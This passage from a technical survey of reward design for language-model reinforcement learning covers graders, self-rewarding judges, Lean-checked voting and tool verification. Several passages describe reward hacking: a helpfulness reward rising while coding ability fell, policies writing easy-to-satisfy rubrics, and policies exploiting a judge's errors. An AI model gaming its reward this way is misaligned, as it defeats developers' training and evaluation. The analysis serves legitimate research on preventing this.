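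The 36-billion-parameter policy solved 28.0% of the test problems before training. It reached 36.6% when unit tests alone selected the training examples and 42.6% when the judge also chose among five actions at each step. It also made fewer avoidable errors, such as opening files that don't exist, and needed 32.0 steps per problem instead of 35.2. Unit tests alone couldn't have produced these last two improvements, because they don't measure how efficiently the policy reached a solution.

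The judge didn't have to be better at the task than the policy. A stronger starting policy solved 48.0% of the problems, compared with 43% for the judge, and training it on the filtered examples still raised its accuracy to 50.6%. Filtering with unit tests alone gave 46.8%. With 500 test problems, these differences could be partly due to chance. The judge also doesn't decide whether an attempt succeeds, so if it favors useless actions, the attempt will probably fail the tests and be left out of the training set. In reinforcement learning, the policy could adapt to the judge's preferences, which this experiment didn't test.

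### A different grader for each task

Developers can also avoid mixing scores by giving each type of task its own grader. Cheng and colleagues did this in their study of six domains, and DeepSeek did it in the later stages of training DeepSeek-R1:

| Task | Six-domain study | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | Answer matching | Answer matching |
| Programming | Unit tests | Unit tests |
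| Science | Learned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters | Answer matching on multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended requests | Not included | Learned reward models |

The choice of grader depends on the question format as well as the task. In the science row, DeepSeek chose a format that a rule can check. Rubrics are another option for open-ended requests.

GRPO makes routing easy because it compares each rollout only with others on the same problem. A helpfulness score of 30 and a unit-test result of 1 never occur in the same group, so they don't need a common scale. But GRPO also gives unreliable graders full weight. When a poor judge ranks a group by style, the advantages are as large as when unit tests rank a group by correctness. Cheng and colleagues partly dealt with this by keeping only those science questions on which a strong model's success rate was at least 50 percentage points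 above a weak model's.

Routing is worthwhile because training on mathematics doesn't improve performance in every domain. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Performance in mathematics, programming and science also improved after training on other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what code does, and questions about tables improved meaningfully only after training on problems from the same domain. Their two final models, trained on all six domains, outperformed the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% across 17 tasks. That result supports training on many domains but doesn't show how much each grader contributed.

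DeepSeek also introduced its learned graders later in training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general plan as verifiable rewards first, then fine-tuning on examples and preference-based learning to improve the model's language. DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage used rule-based rewards, including one for reasoning in a single language, which was added because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English. In the second stage, which lasted 1,700 steps, rules still scored reasoning problems, while learned models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety.

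DeepSeek included the general requests and their preference rewards only in the last 400 of those steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one case, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests. Because all the tasks train the same parameters, reward hacking on one task can hurt performance on others, even when each task has its own grader.

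## Models that judge their own work, and outside checks on them

A language model that can follow grading instructions can grade its own responses. This removes the need for a separate reward model, and it works for essays and advice, where there is no final answer to vote on. But the solver and the judge have the same parameters, so they are likely to share mistakes.

### The self-rewarding loop

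Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on examples of answering and grading, then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each response out of 5, following written instructions.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a preference pair.
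4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

Two rounds of training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers to general requests.

The preference pairs in this loop train the model to answer, so any improvement in its grading is a side effect. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress levels off when judging lags behind answering, which can happen in this setup. Once most responses are good, a judge that hasn't improved can no longer identify the best one, and the pairs carry little information.

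*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by adding a meta-judge. The model grades the same response several times, then compares its gradings and picks the better ones. These choices form a second set of preference pairs, used to train the model's grading. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2. However, the meta-judge is the same model in a third role. If it calculates the cyclist's average speed as 25 km/h, it will probably pick a grading that marks 25 as correct.

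### Tying the judging to known answers

URPO trains one model to answer and to judge, and uses human preferences to correct its judging. Each batch mixes three kinds of data, including mathematics and programming problems and preference data. A rule checks the answers to the problems. For the preference data, the model scores several responses and is rewarded according to how closely its ranking matches the labels. This reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the labels rank three explanations A, B, C and the model's scores rank them A, C, B, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

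For open-ended requests, the policy writes eight responses, reads them all in one prompt and scores them. GRPO uses the scores to reward the responses, not the grading, so training does not directly encourage generous scoring. Raising all eight scores equally would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. The first 100 training steps exclude open-ended requests so that the policy learns to judge responses before its scores are used as rewards.

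Lu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with ordinary GRPO guided by a separate judge that also wrote out its scores. They also varied the mix of data:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics average | Judging (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| GRPO with a separate judge | 42.2 | 32.7 | 83.6 (the judge) |
| URPO, all three kinds of data | 44.8 | 35.7 | not reported |
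| URPO without open-ended requests | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| URPO without reasoning problems | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| URPO without preference data | not reported | not reported | 62.4 |

The paper's two main results, 44.8 for answering and 85.2 for judging, come from different models. The model that scored 85.2 never trained on its own scores, and it answered general requests worse than it did before training. The model trained without reasoning problems is better evidence that one model can do both jobs, since it beat the separate judge at judging and the policy trained with that judge at answering. However, it was much weaker at mathematics than the model trained on the full mix.

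The last row matters most for self-judging. Without human preferences, the model remained a poor judge even though it still trained on checkable reasoning problems. When it trained on human preferences as well, its skill at solving problems helped it judge slightly better than the separate judge, which had trained on preferences alone.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a self-critique rubric reward, in which Moonshot AI's model compares pairs of its own responses to open-ended requests. The rubrics cover general values, known tricks for gaming the reward, and particular types of task. Moonshot keeps updating the critic on responses to problems with checkable answers, on the theory that this also improves its judgment on subjective tasks. Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favor responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. The report evaluates the finished model but doesn't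 compare training runs with and without the self-critique reward, so it gives little evidence of that reward's effect.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a policy that acts as its own generative reward model on hard-to-verify tasks, replacing the scalar reward model that developers traditionally train. Reinforcement learning trains the judging and the answering together, with rubrics to guide the judgments. According to the report, the scoring is highly robust and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but the description of the method gives no figures for either claim. The model's benchmark scores don't substitute for those figures, because DeepSeek trained the released model to imitate more than ten specialists it had trained separately.

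In another design, *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a rubric before each answer, and a separately trained verifier checks the answer against both this rubric and a trusted one. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, average scores on instruction-following tests were 3.9 points higher than with the trusted rubric alone. The policy could exploit this design by writing rubrics that are easy to satisfy. To discourage that, the reward includes a bonus that is largest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. This prevents very short rubrics, but ten trivial criteria would still earn the full bonus. The best results came after only about 90 steps, which may be too few for the policy to learn to exploit this.

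### A frozen copy as the judge

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy, made before training, as the judge. The policy is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The judge compares pairs of rollouts on one criterion at a time, and a rollout's reward for that criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The judge stays the same throughout training, but it starts with one criterion and is given another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion for longer, the policy kept improving on that criterion but the overall quality of its stories peaked near step 100 and then fell.

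Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. These human judgments are unusually direct evidence for a self-judging method, since most others also rely on a language model for the final evaluation. The model also kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps, whereas training against a fixed rubric levelled off after a few hundred.

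Motwani and colleagues also trained the model to answer health questions, using 13 general criteria. The table shows the improvement on HealthBench over the untrained model, along with the result on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had approved:

| Training reward | All of HealthBench | Approved subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| A separate rubric for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
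| Growing rubric, absolute scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparisons | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Most of the gain came from introducing the criteria gradually. Pairwise comparison added little here, but for stories, removing it lowered the win rate on one benchmark from 73.9% to 55.7%. This is probably because a model can meaningfully score whether an answer lists side effects, but not whether a plot is well structured.

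The health results are weaker evidence than the human comparison of stories. The 13 criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so training and testing reward similar things, and those rubrics mostly reward answers for including more. Pairwise judging also takes a lot of compute. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so judging them on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt.

### Should the judge change?

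Lu and colleagues argue that a policy eventually stops improving if its judge does not improve too. A frozen judge, like any fixed reward model, also becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change. Pairwise comparison helps the policy keep improving, because each rollout competes against others that have improved too, but the judge must still be able to distinguish between them.

Developers can't tell from the reward alone whether a judge that changes during training is getting better, because a score of 8 at step 1,000 may not mean what it meant at step 10. A frozen judge doesn't improve, but its faults stay the same, so a developer can measure them once.

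No experiment settles whether a judge should be updated during training. URPO's policy scored 2.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 with an evolving judge than with a fixed, separate one, but it also trained on preference data, which may have improved its answers directly. The main experiments in *Rubric Curriculum RL* don't include an updated judge. URPO's failure without preference data and the results with PRIME suggest that the benefit of updating a judge depends on whether the updates bring in trusted information. PRIME's reward model improved when answer matching corrected it at every step.

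Freezing the judge doesn't guarantee improvement. In a study of cheap rubric judges by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on hard medical questions, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, ended below its starting score.

### A proof before the reward

Majority voting has the same weakness as self-judging, because it rewards a wrong answer when that answer is the most common. Three methods from 2026 keep the vote but add a limited outside check.

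*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to propose an answer. Software translates the problem and the proposed answer into the formal language Lean and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Each group needs only one check, however many different answers it contains.

A proof search can fail even when the answer is correct, because the translation or the search itself may be at fault. When the search finds no valid proof, the method withholds the reward from the answer that won the vote and ranks the remaining rollouts by how many of the others agree with them. In the cyclist group, 25 wins the vote but has no valid proof. The two rollouts that answered 24 agree with each other, so each gets an advantage of +1.20, compared with −1.29 under plain voting. The rollout that answered 50 gets −2.26,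 and the five that answered 25 each get −0.03.

This fallback can also favor a wrong answer, as it would have if 24 had won the vote and the proof search had failed.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks:

| Model | True rewards | Majority vote | Language-model judge | Vote with Lean check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6% | 32.6% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
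| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 41.4% | 41.6% | 43.9% |

On average, the Lean check did as well as true rewards, but it didn't fully replace reference answers on the hardest mathematics. With true rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% on the 2024 AIME and 11.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 13.8% and 7.5% with the Lean check. It made up the loss on other benchmarks, mainly MMLU-Pro.

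The Lean check was also less reliable than one might expect of a proof checker. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for the language-model judge, and it failed to accept 12% of the correct answers. Most of the errors came from translating the problems into Lean.

One comparison in the paper raises doubts about small differences between its runs. When Chen and colleagues fell back on the majority vote after a failed proof, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.2%, compared with 41.4% for plain voting. They conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse. But by their own formula, the reward is the same as in plain voting, because the winning answer gets 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The 7-point gap must therefore come from chance or some other difference between the runs. If chance can produce a gap that large, a lead of 1 or 2 points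 over another method is weak evidence without repeated runs.

### Buying labels for a fifth of the problems

Another way to correct a vote is to pay someone for the right answer. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, allow this for 20% of the training problems and ask which labels are worth buying. They measure a label's value by how much it would change the training signal. For each problem, they compute the advantages with the true answer and with the voted one, and take the distance between the two lists:

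$$s = \lVert A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{vote}} \rVert$$

For the cyclist group, this distance is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight rollouts, because the signal from the vote is almost directly opposite to the true one. If all eight answers are wrong and the vote picks one that appears twice, the distance is only 2.83. If the vote is right, the distance is 0, so the label would be wasted.

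Computing this distance requires the label, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it beforehand. One small classifier estimates whether the vote is right, from features such as the spread of the answers, the lengths of the responses and the model's internal activations. CARE trains the model on the votes rated most likely to be right. A second classifier picks which of the remaining problems would be most valuable to label, and CARE drops the others.

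Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 problems and averaged six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | Majority vote | Vote plus 20% random labels | CARE, 20% chosen labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

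Random labels didn't help. Four-fifths of the problems still used votes, and the wrong ones among them still caused collapse.

Choosing the labels well explains only part of CARE's advantage. In another run, Wang and colleagues chose labels using the true distances, which are unavailable in practice, and kept the votes for all other problems. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.5%, 4.1 points less than with CARE. CARE's main additional step is to discard or downweight votes that appear unreliable. With every other way of choosing labels, training on the purchased labels alone beat training on both labels and votes. A developer with a small budget should therefore compare any mixture of the two with training only on the labeled problems.

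### A tool that changes the weight of a vote

The third method, from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, needs no labels or proofs. A language model translates each rollout's reasoning into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the rollout's answer. If they match, the rollout's vote counts five times. In the cyclist group, two verified votes for 24 would count as ten and beat five unverified votes for 25. If two of the rollouts that answered 25 also passed this check, 25 would win again, by 13 to 10.

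The method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The largest relative gain was on the 2024 AIME, where the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On the easier MATH-500, the same model's score rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%. The five-point AIME gain is only one and a half questions, but it is harder to attribute the improvement across all five models to luck.

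Only a quarter of the rollouts the verifier approved for this model were correct. Its other error rates imply that about 13% of all the rollouts were correct, so approval still nearly doubled the chance that a rollout was correct. The weight has to be moderate because approval is informative but often wrong. Counting only the approved votes was less reliable, because it discarded many correct rollouts and relied entirely on approvals that were usually wrong.

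In some cases the check didn't help. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters wrote such faulty programs that the labels became less stable than with plain voting. On easy problems, the check mostly confirmed the answer that had won the vote. When the policy could call the tool while solving problems, accuracy fell below that of plain voting, apparently because mistakes in using the tool were mixed with mistakes in reasoning.

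The benefit was largest on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Plain voting lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting checked by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. These puzzles translate easily into formal constraints, so the solver can work out almost the whole answer.

### Is judging easier than solving?

Self-judging depends on the idea that a model can recognize a good response more easily than it can write one. This is clearly true for some problems. Finding a whole number that satisfies $x^3 + x = 30$ takes some searching, but checking 3 takes one line. Programs with thorough test suites and proofs in Lean are also easier to check than to write.

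Motwani and colleagues tested the idea by having a model write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen story against a single random attempt. The chosen story won more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

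A positive gap shows only that the judge does better than a coin toss. The gap is the average quality of the chosen response minus the average quality of a single response. If one of two stories is good and the judge picks it 55% of the time, the gap is positive even though the judge is wrong in 45% of cases. A policy trained against the judge can exploit those errors far more thoroughly than random sampling would.

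The case for self-judging is weakest when the judge sees only a final answer. To check that a cyclist's average speed is 24, a judge without a reference answer has to work out the travel times again. If the policy can't do this as a solver, it probably can't do it as a judge. Self-judging is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a policy has the most to learn. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements that fit this. A verifier without reference answers wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong responses that the verifier caught also fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger, probably because the mistakes became more plausible.

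Tools can restore the advantage. The verifier that raised the Qwen model's AIME score by 5 points could solve only 1.7% of AIME problems itself. It could still help because it only had to translate the other model's reasoning into code, and Python did the arithmetic. When the Qwen model translated its own reasoning instead, its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, though two other models gained almost as much this way as with the separate verifier.

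Training rewards errors that the solver and the judge share. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 24, and a policy answers 24 in 40% of its attempts and 25 in the other 60%. As a judge, it solves the problem again and accepts any answer that matches its own. It then accepts 60% of the wrong answers and rejects 60% of the right ones, so $J$ is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and training moves the policy toward 25. Now suppose the judge is a different model that uses the same method and also gets 24 in 40% of its attempts, but usually makes other mistakes and gets 25 in only 10%. $J$ is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.3, and training moves the policy toward 24, even though this judge is no better at solving the problem than the first.

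Judging with a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. A Python interpreter or Lean's kernel won't mistakenly average two speeds on its own, but the model that translates the problem into code might.
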